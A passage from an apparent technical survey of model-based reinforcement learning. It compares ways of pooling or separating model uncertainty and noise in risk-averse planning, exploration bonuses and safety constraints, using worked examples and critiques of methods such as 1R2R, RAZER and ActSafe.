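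The ensemble matters more on the standard D4RL robot datasets, where the dynamics have no noise. Without risk aversion, the value estimate diverged in at least one training run on several datasets, including the hopper and the walker with random data. It also diverged on those two with a single model instead of an ensemble. The full method trained stably and was competitive with the best risk-neutral methods.

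Rigter and colleagues also added random pushes, like gusts of wind, to the hopper and the walker. Removing risk aversion made training diverge on three of these 12 datasets. But on nine of the 12, at least one of four risk-neutral methods had a better CVaR than 1R2R. This comparison favours the risk-neutral methods, because it picks the best of the four after the results are known. The gap was about two points or less on four of the nine datasets. 1R2R lost more clearly on the other five, which included all four datasets that mix mediocre and expert behaviour. On one of these four, TD3+BC, a model-free method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, scored 60.2 against 10.8 for 1R2R. Rigter and colleagues point to earlier findings that model-based methods do worse on such mixed data.

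Risk aversion is also not the only thing that keeps the policy near the data. Training on simulated transitions alone reduced the CVaR on one walker dataset from 46.0 to 1.8. The risk level and rollout length were chosen for each dataset by performance in the true environment, which an operator with only logs could not measure.

None of these experiments compares pooling with splitting. Rigter and colleagues did not test a version averse only to disagreement, or one that weights the two uncertainties unequally. The closest comparison is with CODAC, a model-free method that handles the two uncertainties with separate techniques. CODAC scored higher than 1R2R on the currency task, with a CVaR of 67.6, and much lower on the HIV task, with 26.7. The two methods differ in so many other ways that neither result is much evidence about pooling.

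Pooling can also help a planner that is not averse to risk. In *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, Sharma and Precup (2026) merge disagreement and noise into one normal distribution and compute the expected value of the next state exactly. On two simple control tasks with noisy observations, this worked better than planning with the mean prediction alone, because the average of a curved value function depends on the spread. They did not test disagreement or noise alone.

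### Two actions with the same odds

An agent can choose between two actions. The first costs 0 or 2, decided by a fair coin each time. The second costs the same amount every time, either 0 or 2, and the agent considers both amounts equally likely. The uncertainty is all noise for the first action and all model uncertainty for the second. In a single trial, both actions have an even chance of costing 0 or 2, so any risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the cost scores them the same.

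Over 100 trials, the two actions carry very different risks. The coin's total cost has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so its worst 10% of totals average about 118. The other action's total is either 0 or 200, and its worst 10% average 200. An agent that must commit to one of them should prefer the coin if it is at all risk-averse.

Learning reverses this. Suppose the agent tries the unknown action once, keeps it if the cost is 0 and otherwise switches to the coin. Its total cost is 0 half the time and averages 101 otherwise, for an overall average of about 50. Even the worst 10% of totals average about 115, slightly less than if the agent had used the coin from the start.

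1R2R can't distinguish the two actions at any horizon, because it draws its candidates from the whole ensemble at every step, which makes the unknown action behave like a coin flip in its rollouts. The redrawing causes this problem. A single CVaR of the total cost, with the true model fixed for all 100 trials, produces every ranking above without any weights. Much of the argument for a larger $w_E$ is that model error persists while noise averages out, but that reason no longer applies if the designer uses one measure for the whole deployment.

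In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes had already done something close to this. Their agent starts with a belief about which model is true, updates it after every transition, and maximises the CVaR of the total reward. They prove that this CVaR equals the expected reward against an adversary who can make both bad models and bad luck within a model more likely. When the CVaR covers the worst 10% of outcomes, the adversary can multiply the probability of any model and history by at most 10 in total. If it makes a bad model five times as likely, it can make bad luck within that model at most twice as likely.

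This objective is hard to optimise because the agent's decision can depend on everything it has seen, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon. Rigter and colleagues approximate the solution by searching a tree of possible futures, and their method outperformed the baselines on the two domains they tried.

### Static and dynamic risk

The CVaR of a total is a *static* risk measure, while the step-by-step version is *dynamic*. For rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a one-step measure $\rho$, the dynamic version is

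$$r_0+\rho\bigl(\gamma r_1+\rho(\gamma^2r_2+\dots)\bigr).$$

Under a static measure, the best action can depend on the rewards the agent has already received. After a very good start, its total reward may stay out of the worst 10% whatever it does, so it can take risks that it would avoid after a bad start. Under a dynamic measure, the best action depends only on the current state, which lets 1R2R use a standard learning algorithm with few changes.

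The drawback is that the pessimism compounds, as in Rigter's two-step example. If the noise and the persistent model error in the earlier 100-step example are both normally distributed, the penalties for the worst 10% are as follows.

| Measure | With the model error | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Static, on the total cost | 24.8 | 17.6 |
| Dynamic, with the error redrawn at each step | 176.4 | 175.5 |

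The dynamic penalty is about seven times the static one and barely reflects the model error. To bring it down to 24.8, a designer would have to average over roughly the worst 87% of outcomes at each step instead of the worst 10%. This fits how Rigter and colleagues tuned 1R2R. They judged policies by the static CVaR of the worst 10% but trained them on the worst 50%, 70% or 90% at each step. They acknowledge that a dynamic measure is hard to choose and interpret, but argue that penalising uncertainty at every step keeps the policy from leaving the region the data covers. A static version would probably need to simulate whole runs, over which model errors compound.

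A different risk measure can't easily remove this conflict. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies criteria that compute a policy's expected return under each candidate model and apply a risk measure to the results. Among monotone measures that depend only on the distribution of returns, only the worst case and the best case allow a Bellman equation when the true model stays fixed. The average also allows one if the model changes at random at every step, but CVaR doesn't in either case.

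The average fails even for a fixed model. In their example, an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves a state. At each step it stays with an unknown probability $X$, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 1/2. If $X$ is fixed, the expected discounted total is $\mathbb E[1/(1-X/2)]=2\log2\approx1.39$. If $X$ is redrawn at every step, it is $4/3\approx1.33$. When $X$ is fixed, having stayed once is evidence that $X$ is high, and a score that depends only on the state can't include this evidence.

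Benyamine and colleagues list several ways around the theorem. A designer can add information to the state, as the history-based method above does, or optimise the objective directly by gradient descent. Depeweg and colleagues' policy search uses gradients through whole rollouts, so it does not need a Bellman equation. A designer can also apply risk measures step by step, but the resulting criterion is harder to interpret.

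### Risk measures in two layers

Another group of criteria treats the two uncertainties as layers, with noise inside each model and uncertainty about the model outside. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, average over the noise first and apply a utility function to each model's expected return. Written for costs, with $m$ for a candidate model and $\theta>0$ for an agent that avoids risk, the agent minimises

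$$\frac1\theta\log\mathbb E_m\Bigl[e^{\theta\,\mathbb E[C\mid m]}\Bigr].$$

For small $\theta$, this criterion is roughly the expected cost plus $\theta/2$ times the epistemic variance of the total cost. Noise affects it only through each model's average cost, so it resembles the one with $w_A=0$. With $\theta=1$, the coin scores 1 and the unknown action scores $\log\frac{1+e^2}{2}\approx1.43$.

They contrast this with applying the utility to the return and then averaging over models. This second objective is the ordinary exponential utility of the pooled distribution and gives both actions a value of 1.43, so they are mistaken in describing it as sensitive only to noise.

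One of their algorithms is a policy gradient that weights each model by $e^{\theta\,\mathbb E[C\mid m]}$, so models in which the policy does badly count for more. For the unknown action with $\theta=1$, the bad model gets 88% of the weight. In experiments on a small grid world, averaged over about 100 runs, the risk-averse agent behaved almost exactly like the risk-neutral one. In an option-pricing task, the policy with $\theta=0.001$ was overly cautious, while those with 0.01 and 0.1 behaved much like a risk-neutral policy. Larger values should make the agent more cautious, so $\theta$ did not control caution as intended.

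A *nested* risk measure allows aversion to both noise and model uncertainty. *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) applies one measure to the noise within each model and another to the results across models. It proves that the combination is *coherent* (satisfying a standard set of axioms, including monotonicity) if both measures are. The designer can choose the two levels of caution separately, without the faults of a variance penalty. The table compares several criteria on a single trial of the two actions.

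| Criterion | Coin | Unknown action |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the worst half, pooled | 2 | 2 |
| Exponential utility of the cost, $\theta=1$ | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Exponential utility of each model's expected cost, $\theta=1$ | 1 | 1.43 |
| Average over noise, then CVaR of the worst half of models | 1 | 2 |
| CVaR of the worst half over noise, then average over models | 2 | 1 |

With nesting, the standard deviations in the normal case used for 1R2R add directly rather than under a square root, so CVaR of the worst 10% in both layers gives a penalty of $1.755\,|K|(\sigma_E+\sigma_A)$. With $\sigma_E=0.1$, $\sigma_A=1$ and a slope of 1, model uncertainty adds 0.18 to the nested penalty but only 0.009 to the pooled one, so it still raises the nested penalty noticeably in a noisy state. The nested measure is more pessimistic overall because it averages the worst outcomes under the worst models.

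Eriksson and colleagues tested nesting on a simulated five-lane highway with ten other cars, using four model-free networks that each predict a distribution of returns. Over 20 runs, the agent crashed an average of 341 times during training with nested CVaR (standard error 44), 617 times with no risk aversion, and 646 times with what they call additive risk. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024), in *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration*, also object to additive combinations, which they say lead to excessive risk-taking.

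The drop in crashes is large, but the additive baseline in *SENTINEL* is weak. It takes the CVaR of the noise within each network and then averages over networks, so it is not averse to model uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues' criterion is averse to it when $w_E$ is positive, so the result is not evidence against that criterion. Eriksson and colleagues also did not test a pooled CVaR on the highway. In a separate calculation with 100 normal distributions, they found that the nested measure came closer than the additive one to the CVaR of the pooled data. If the pooled CVaR is the target, though, a program can compute it directly by pooling the samples.

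A designer can also nest risk measures over time. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) applies a risk measure to the posterior over models at every step and updates the posterior with new observations, so that a plan preferred now is still preferred later. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) notes that this risk measure acts on expected costs, which leaves the agent neutral to noise. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) allows a wide class of loss functions in place of the expected cost, which makes it possible to penalise noise.

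### Whether unknown odds deserve an extra penalty

Repetition and learning give good reasons to treat the coin and the unknown action differently. If the agent will face the choice only once, neither reason applies, and the question is whether unknown odds are in themselves worse than known ones. Economists call a preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*. In Daniel Ellsberg's standard examples from 1961, many people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of coloured balls than on one with an unknown mix. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) explain in their survey that such choices conflict with the idea that probabilities can represent people's beliefs.

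Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give a formula for this preference. The agent ranks an option by

$$\mathbb E_m\bigl[\phi\bigl(\mathbb E[u\mid m]\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $u$ is the utility of the outcome and $\phi$ is an increasing function. If $\phi$ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility and the two actions tie. If $\phi$ curves downward, the agent prefers the coin. The agent's beliefs about the models are separate from its attitude to not knowing which is true, much as the epistemic variance is separate from $w_E$. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's objective has this form, with utility equal to minus the cost and an exponential $\phi$. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give axioms for such preferences and study the case where the agent believes that data could reveal the true model. The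 unknown action fits this case, since one trial settles it.

The objection from expected utility is that both actions offer the same chance of the same costs, so an agent that cares only about costs has no reason to prefer either one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, add that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision.

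A simple example shows that the criterion above can lead an agent to avoid information. Suppose a fair coin is about to land, and a hidden switch is set to heads or tails with equal probability. A gamble costs 2 if the coin and switch match and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is 1 for either switch setting, so with $\theta=1$ the gamble scores 1 and the agent prefers it to a certain cost of 1.2. If the agent then sees the coin land on heads, the cost depends only on the switch. The gamble now scores 1.43, so the agent chooses the certain cost instead. Tails would have the same effect. An agent that foresees this would accept an extra cost of up to 0.2 to avoid seeing the coin, although the coin reveals nothing about the switch. The pooled exponential utility is 1.43 both before and after the agent sees the coin, so an agent that uses it never changes its mind.

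A planner that penalises only model uncertainty and replans after every observation could reverse itself in this way. This is less likely if the designer optimises a policy once and then keeps it fixed.

Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009) report in *Decision theory under uncertainty* that leading authors in the field replied to the critique. Agents that guard against the worst model in a set have a partial remedy, since their plans stay consistent if the set has a structure called *rectangular* and information arrives in a fixed order. In reinforcement learning, this structure means that the model's errors in different states are unrelated, which excludes the persistent errors that matter most over long rollouts.

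A more basic defence is that the probabilities may not be trustworthy. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *REJOINDER*, themselves credit the founders of the ambiguity literature with exposing a real weakness in the Bayesian method, which is that it provides no standard for what makes a belief reasonable. The weakness is obvious in a dynamics ensemble, where the belief is an equal weight on each of five networks that may share the same errors. A designer with no preference for known odds can still have good reason to penalise disagreement between the networks heavily, because it tends to understate their error.

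Such a designer could correct the estimate and then pool. If the true epistemic standard deviation is $c$ times the ensemble's, the pooled penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{c^2\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2}$, as it would be with separate weights satisfying $w_E=c\,w_A$. The multipliers that Singh fitted for the robot model are corrections of this kind. Rigter and colleagues concede that separately adjustable aversion may matter when the estimates of the two uncertainties are poorly calibrated.

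## Seeking model uncertainty and avoiding noise during exploration

Correcting the estimate of model uncertainty and then pooling it with noise makes sense only if the agent should avoid both. An agent that gathers its own data may do better by avoiding noise and seeking model uncertainty. A pooled measure can't do this because it gives both the same sign. Depeweg and colleagues' criterion can't either, because it squares its weights, so they can't have opposite signs.

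### Three routes to one destination

Suppose a delivery robot can take a known route, a windy route or an unexplored route. Its ensemble gives these estimates for one trip:

| Route | Predicted cost | Standard deviation from model uncertainty | Standard deviation from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Windy | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Unexplored | 11 | 3 | 1 |

The robot scores each option by its predicted cost, adding the standard deviation of a kind of uncertainty to avoid it or subtracting the standard deviation to seek it. It then chooses the option with the lowest score.

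| Model uncertainty | Noise | Known | Windy | Unexplored | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Ignore | 10 | 9 | 11 | Windy |
| Avoid | Avoid | 11 | 13 | 15 | Known |
| Avoid | Seek | 9 | 5 | 13 | Windy |
| Seek | Seek | 9 | 5 | 7 | Windy |
| Seek | Avoid | 11 | 13 | 9 | Unexplored |

A robot that avoids both model uncertainty and noise takes the known route every day. It never collects data from the unexplored route, so that route's score never changes. This can hurt its long-run performance. Suppose lower averages are better, the unexplored route's true average is equally likely to be 8 or 14, and one trip is enough to tell which. The first trip averages 1 more than the known route, but there is a half chance that the robot can then average 2 less on every later trip. Over 100 trips, trying the route once lowers the expected total by 98.

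A robot that seeks both model uncertainty and noise takes the windy route every day, because noise doesn't shrink with experience. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes how an agent that seeks surprise will learn to sit in front of a noisy television, even if the picture contains no useful information.

When the weights on model uncertainty and noise have opposite signs, the robot tries the unexplored route, and the bonus for model uncertainty disappears once it knows the route's cost. If the route then scores 9, the robot keeps using it. If it scores 15, the robot goes back to the known route, which scores 11.

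The bonus works only if the uncertainty estimate reflects what the agent doesn't know. If the ensemble members shared an error and the estimated model uncertainty were 0.5 instead of 3, the unexplored route would score 11.5 and the robot would stay on the known one. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, prove that an agent can keep making this kind of mistake indefinitely. In their example, an agent choosing between two options starts out confident and wrong. Its low uncertainty gives it little reason to explore, and with high probability it keeps choosing the worse option.

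### How RAZER plans

Vlastelica and colleagues give the two uncertainties opposite signs in RAZER, the planner they tested in the lava maze mentioned earlier. At every real step, RAZER samples many action sequences, scores each one in the learned model and samples again near the best. In the maze it uses 128 sequences of 30 steps and three rounds of sampling. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and starts over. The score of a sequence $u$, where lower is better, is

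$$J(u)=\bar c(u)+w_A\sum_t\sqrt{V^A_t}-w_E\sum_t\sqrt{V^E_t}+c_{\max}\sum_t\,[\,p_t>\delta\,].$$

The expected cost $\bar c(u)$ comes from *particles*, simulated copies of the system that receive the same actions but separately sampled noise. At each step, a randomly chosen ensemble member predicts a particle's next state. The noise term $V^A_t$ is the average variance that the members predict for the particles at step $t$.

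RAZER measures disagreement between ensemble members in a separate rollout without noise, in which mean predictions become the next inputs. With noise, the particles would scatter, and members that started from different particles would predict different states even if they had learned the same dynamics. The epistemic term $V^E_t$ is the variance of the members' predicted means plus the variance of their predicted variances.

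The second part includes disagreement that the ordinary variance split leaves out. The members of the earlier ensemble have identical means but variances of 0.4, 0.4, 3.6 and 3.6, so the ordinary epistemic variance is 0, while RAZER's is 2.56. But the two parts have different units. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the first by $10^4$ and the second by $10^8$, so the choice of units can determine which one dominates.

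The last term penalises plans likely to violate a constraint. RAZER fits a normal distribution to the particles at each step and uses it to calculate the probability $p_t$ that the system is in a forbidden region. The bracket equals 1 if this probability exceeds the threshold $\delta$ and 0 otherwise, so a large $c_{\max}$ practically rules the plan out. This term uses the total spread, and Vlastelica and colleagues consider separating model uncertainty from noise here "neither required nor desirable". But changing the ensemble member at every step can make the spread too narrow, as in the 100-step example.

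### RAZER's experiments

The baseline is PETS, a 2018 planner that uses the same kind of ensemble but minimises only the expected cost. The maze, BridgeMaze, has three bridges over lava. The upper bridge is long but walled, the lower is shorter but open, and the middle is the shortest but has random crosswinds.

Both planners alternated between collecting five runs of 80 steps and retraining the model. PETS found a way over the lower bridge and kept using it, so its model learned little about the rest of the maze. RAZER covered more of the maze as the bonus weight $w_E$ rose from 0.005 to 0.05, with five runs per setting.

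To test the noise penalty, Vlastelica and colleagues gave both planners the same model, trained on data from a run with $w_E=0.05$. In the resulting 50 runs, described earlier, success rose from 58% without the penalty (PETS) to as much as 96% with it (RAZER), but still larger penalties made the agent too slow.

PETS avoided the middle bridge when it had only its own data, but with the better model it sometimes tried to cross there and usually failed. One reason is that rollouts can miss rare disasters. If a fall has a 5% chance and a plan has 20 particles, all of them get across 36% of the time, and a search over 128 plans favours those whose particles happened not to fall. The noise penalty doesn't depend on sampling a fall, because the networks output the variance directly. Using more particles or penalising falls more heavily might also have helped. The improvement is too large to come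 from chance variation in the wind, but all the runs used one trained model, so they don't show how results vary between models.

The second task, Noisy-HalfCheetah, is a simulated two-legged runner whose actions become noisy above a certain speed. Both planners learned their models from scratch and had 45,000 data points after 150 rounds. PETS sped up, lost its balance and ended up slower, while RAZER with a noise penalty reached higher returns sooner. Under a virtual low ceiling, RAZER broke the height limit much less often than PETS, even though both had the same penalty for violations. Vlastelica and colleagues write that violations became rare as $\delta$ increased. The formula implies the opposite, since a higher threshold tolerates more risk, so the effect of $\delta$ is unclear.

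In the third task, a robot arm moves a box across a table while noise loosens its grip in part of the workspace. With a noise penalty, the arm slid the box through the noisy part and lifted it only afterwards. It dropped the box in fewer than 20 of 100 runs, even with considerable noise. In the fourth task, a four-legged robot must lean towards a target without touching a fragile object. RAZER almost always kept to the constraint, but its tracking was slightly less accurate.

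These last two tasks used copies of the true noisy simulator instead of learned models, so there was no model uncertainty. They therefore test planning under noise but not the separation of noise from model uncertainty.

### Whether separation is essential

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization*, the conference version of this work, that separating the uncertainties is "essential" to performing well in uncertain and safety-critical environments. Their experiments support the weaker claim that a disagreement bonus improves coverage and a noise penalty improves success when noise and danger occur together. None of their baselines seeks or penalises total uncertainty. A planner with a bonus for total uncertainty might well have lingered on the windy bridge, as they argue. But a penalty on total uncertainty might have done almost as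 well as the noise penalty, since the well-trained model probably had little disagreement left.

The maze tests also used the bonus to collect data, then varied the noise penalty after the model was finished. A designer who needs a bonus at one time and a penalty at another can switch the sign of a single estimate. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) does this with disagreement. Before each action, it simulates several steps from each of a set of candidate actions and totals the predicted reward and the disagreement. It subtracts the disagreement from the reward during simulated rollouts, where model errors would mislead the policy, and adds it in the real environment, where new data will correct those errors. Adding this to existing methods nearly doubled their sample efficiency. It resolves the conflict for model uncertainty but does not penalize noise.

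*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) compared a planner that received a bonus for mutual information with one that received a bonus for the total entropy of its predictions. This comparison is missing for RAZER's bonus. Both planners used ensembles and had 1,000 real steps to solve a noisy version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

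| Noise | Solved with epistemic bonus | Solved with total-uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the state | 18 of 20 runs | 8 of 20 runs |
| Constant | 17 of 20 runs | 10 of 20 runs |

By Fisher's exact test, gaps this large would arise by chance about twice in 1,000 experiments for the state-dependent noise and 4 times in 100 for the constant noise. The smaller gap with constant noise is to be expected because, when every state is equally noisy, differences in total uncertainty come mainly from model uncertainty. State-dependent noise instead draws the agent to the noisiest states. But even constant noise keeps the total-uncertainty bonus from fading. Caron and colleagues prove that the epistemic bonus does fade to zero with more data if the agent's beliefs converge on the true dynamics.

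This result is good evidence for separating model uncertainty from noise when the agent seeks one of them. The experiment doesn't test a noise penalty, and its task has no dangerous states. The bonus also needed planning to be useful here, since a model-free agent with the same epistemic bonus never solved the constant-noise version within 1,000 steps.

Ma and Lee tested a different kind of bonus in small problems where the agent can update its beliefs exactly. Instead of adding a bonus to the predicted reward, their agent uses

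$$(1-P_U)\,r+P_U\,\mathcal E,$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward, $\mathcal E$ the epistemic uncertainty and $P_U$ that uncertainty as a fraction of its maximum. The predicted reward therefore counts for less where it is least reliable. On a five-state chain with random transitions, this earned an average of 3,473 over 500 runs, against 3,078 for a similar planner without a bonus. Three methods with additive bonuses earned between 3,430 and 3,465, so on this problem having a bonus mattered much more than its form.

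### When noise attracts an epistemic bonus

Using disagreement to guide exploration reduces an agent's attraction to noise but does not remove it. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) gave a Mountain Car agent an extra action that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. They measured how much of the state space each method visited, using five seeds per method.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
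|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The *learning progress* bonus is their own method. It rewards the agent for transitions on which the model's error has fallen since its last update, which does not happen with pure noise. It lost the least coverage under noise, but its lead over disagreement is within chance variation, given a spread of about 15 points between seeds. Hou and colleagues argue that separating model uncertainty from noise takes a lot of data, so noise dominates the early bonuses.

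An agent rewarded for seeking epistemic variance would be drawn to noise for a while even if it estimated that variance perfectly. Suppose an agent has visited a place $n$ times, knows that the noise variance there is $\sigma^2$ and has no other information about the average outcome. The epistemic variance is $\sigma^2/n$, but the mutual information between the next outcome and the unknown average is $\tfrac12\log(1+1/n)$, which doesn't depend on the noise. After four visits, two places with noise variances of 1 and 16 have epistemic variances of 0.25 and 4, but both have a mutual information of 0.11 nats. Mutual information is therefore the better bonus. This may partly explain why the epistemic bonus coped better with noise in Caron and colleagues' experiment.

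RAZER uses variances, but its noise penalty limits how long a noisy place attracts the agent. If the ensemble members agree about the noise variance, the two uncertainty terms for such a place add up to $\sigma(w_A-w_E/\sqrt n)$ after $n$ visits. With $w_E$ three times $w_A$, the place attracts the agent until the ninth visit and repels it afterwards.

Some bonuses called "information gain" also measure noise. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, report that a Dreamer agent with such a bonus became fixated on randomly moving walls. This bonus compares the latent state the agent predicted with the one it inferred after seeing the outcome. For a fair coin flip, the bonus is $\log 2\approx0.69$ every time, even if the agent knows that the coin is fair. The result is therefore a reason for caution about this measure, but only weak evidence against bonuses that measure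 model uncertainty alone.

### Exploring where safety predictions are unreliable

The disagreement bonus is largest where data are scarce, and the constraint penalty there depends on the same model. Suppose RAZER predicts that a robot will be 3 units from the lava, with a standard deviation of 1. Under a normal distribution, the chance of falling in is about 0.1%, so a planner with a 1% threshold accepts the plan. If the model understates the standard deviation by a factor of three, the real chance is 16%, but the plan still passes the constraint and the bonus encourages it.

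Vlastelica and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with too little data may enter unsafe regions because it underestimates the uncertainty. They propose using the bonus to collect more data, but this requires visiting those regions. In a simulated maze, the agent can fall into lava many times without real harm. They report how much of the maze the agent covered, but not how often it fell while exploring.

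Mantiuk and colleagues counted deaths in a grid world with slippery ice and fatal lava. One agent sought information gain, using a table of transition counts and a bonus for how much it expected to learn. Over 10,000 steps, it discovered the most states, but often slid into the lava while learning how the ice behaved. They then added a reward for *empowerment*, which measures how much the agent's actions determine what happens next. Empowerment is low where outcomes are noisy, so rewarding it partly penalises noise. The combined agent discovered more states per death. However, it avoided the ice only after learning that it couldn't control its movements there, so its first visits were still dangerous.

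An agent that is optimistic about rare disasters can cause many of them while learning, even if its objective is risk-averse. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) presents an exploration method for quickly learning a policy with a good CVaR. For an action the agent has tried $n$ times, the method moves a fraction $c/\sqrt n$ of the probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. With $c=1$, an action with a 5% chance of disaster appears free of disaster until the agent has tried it 400 times, by which point about 20 disasters would be expected. Keramati and colleagues therefore recommend the method for outcomes that are "undesirable but not catastrophic". In simulations of diabetes and HIV treatment, it learned substantially faster than simpler exploration strategies.

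Another option is to tighten the safety rule in unfamiliar situations instead of encouraging the agent to seek them out. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the model's recent prediction error to lower the threshold at which a safety system intervenes. Prediction error reflects noise as well as model uncertainty, but this does little harm here because caution is a reasonable response to either. However, the car has no incentive to look for unfamiliar situations, so it learns only from those it happens to meet. Methods with formal guarantees keep this incentive but restrict how the agent can explore. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), for example, the agent seeks informative states only with policies that are safe under every dynamics model it still considers possible.

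## Using the uncertainties in safety constraints and filters

A penalty on risk can't guarantee that harm stays below a fixed level, because enough expected reward will outweigh the penalty. A designer who needs a fixed limit can impose a constraint, which rules out every policy that exceeds the limit, or add a filter, which overrides unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. Both rely on predictions from the same uncertain model, so the designer still has to decide how to weigh model uncertainty and noise.

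### Penalties, constraints and filters

Suppose a turbine operator can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Extra income per run | Chance of damage per run |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0% |
| Moderate | 4 | 1% |
| Aggressive | 10 | 2% |

With a penalty of $w$ for each percentage point of risk, the policies score 0, $4-w$ and $10-2w$. The aggressive policy scores highest if $w$ is below 5, and the cautious one does if $w$ is above 5. No weight gives the moderate policy, but a 1% limit on the chance of damage does. The effect of a given weight also depends on the size of the rewards. With $w=6$ the operator gets the cautious policy, but if the price of electricity doubles, the extra income becomes 0, 8 and 20, and the same weight gives the aggressive policy. The 1% limit still gives the moderate one.

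A *constrained Markov decision process* formalises such a limit. The agent maximises the expected total reward $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi)\le d$, where $J_c$ is the expected total of a separate safety cost, such as 1 per collision, and $d$ is a budget. Lagrangian methods, a common solution, penalise this cost with a weight that rises while the estimated cost is above the budget and falls while it is below. In the turbine example, the weight would fluctuate around 5 and the policy would switch between cautious and aggressive. The risk could average 1%, but it would be 2% in every aggressive run.

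*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that Lagrangian methods stayed within their cost budgets more consistently than another method, CPO, on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. Neither method guarantees that any given run will be safe, and errors in estimating the cost can push even the average over the budget. Because the budget limits only the average cost, it also allows some bad runs. If one run in ten costs 250 and the rest cost nothing, the average of 25 satisfies a budget of 25.

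A filter checks each proposed action and, if it looks unsafe, substitutes a similar action that looks safe. The check does not depend on reward, so a high reward cannot override it. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2025) notes that a designer can add a filter to any existing agent, but the filtered agent may explore very badly and never find a good policy.

Some evidence comes from MPPI planners, which sample many action sequences and favour the best. *BC-MPPI* (2025) reports that a version that minimised CVaR had about a tenth as many crashes in simulated racing and kept its normal lap times, and that a version that passed every command through a filter never left the track. These results come from separate experiments, so they aren't a direct comparison.

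Penalizing model uncertainty can also fail because the places with high uncertainty may not be the dangerous ones. In *Learning from World Feedback*, such penalties raised a planner's collision rate from 26% to 34%. The paper recommends measuring danger more directly, for example by the distance to the nearest obstacle and the time until a collision.

### A one per cent chance of failure

Suppose a designer has 100 equally plausible models of a plant and is considering two policies. Under the first policy, 99 models predict no failure and one predicts failure in every run. Under the second, all 100 models predict a 1% chance of failure in each run.

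| | One model predicts certain failure | Every model predicts 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in one run | 1% | 1% |
| Variance from model uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Variance from noise | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Highest chance under any model | 100% | 1% |
| Expected failures in 100 runs | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100 runs | 1% | 63% |
| Chance of failure after one successful run | 0% | 1% |

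A limit on the chance of failure in a single run treats the two policies alike. That chance is an average over models and noise together,

$$P(\text{failure})=\mathbb E_W\bigl[P(\text{failure}\mid W)\bigr],$$

so calculating it takes the whole predictive distribution. A designer who counted only noise would put the risk of the policy with the dissenting model at zero, and one who counted only disagreement would put the other policy's risk at zero. RAZER's constraint term uses the total spread for this reason.

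The split between model uncertainty and noise matters when the agent can learn between runs, because one successful run rules out the model that predicts certain failure. If the operator stops for good after the first failure, the expected number of failures over 100 planned runs is 0.01 for the policy that this model predicts will fail and 0.63 for the policy whose risk comes from noise. An operator who installs a policy on 100 turbines at once can't learn between runs, so the first policy then has a 1% chance of wrecking all 100.

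The split also matters if the designer requires safety under every plausible model. With a limit of 1%, this rule rejects the policy for which one model's prediction differs from the rest, and accepts the other. The rule makes sense if the designer doesn't trust the one-in-a-hundred weight on that model, which is often just a by-product of how the program generated the models. But a single far-fetched model can rule out a good policy, so the designer has to decide which models count as plausible.

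A program can check only the models it has. If one in a hundred models in a large population predicts failure, a random sample of five has a 5% chance of including at least one that does. With a sample of 30 the chance is 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 300.

### Safety under every plausible model

ActSafe, by As and colleagues, applies this rule to an agent that learns in the real environment. The method models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted mean $\mu_n$ and an epistemic standard deviation $\sigma_n$ after $n$ episodes. A model is plausible if its predictions stay within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of $\mu_n$ everywhere, where $\beta_n$ sets the level of confidence. The agent may use a policy only if the policy's expected safety cost is within the budget under the worst plausible model.

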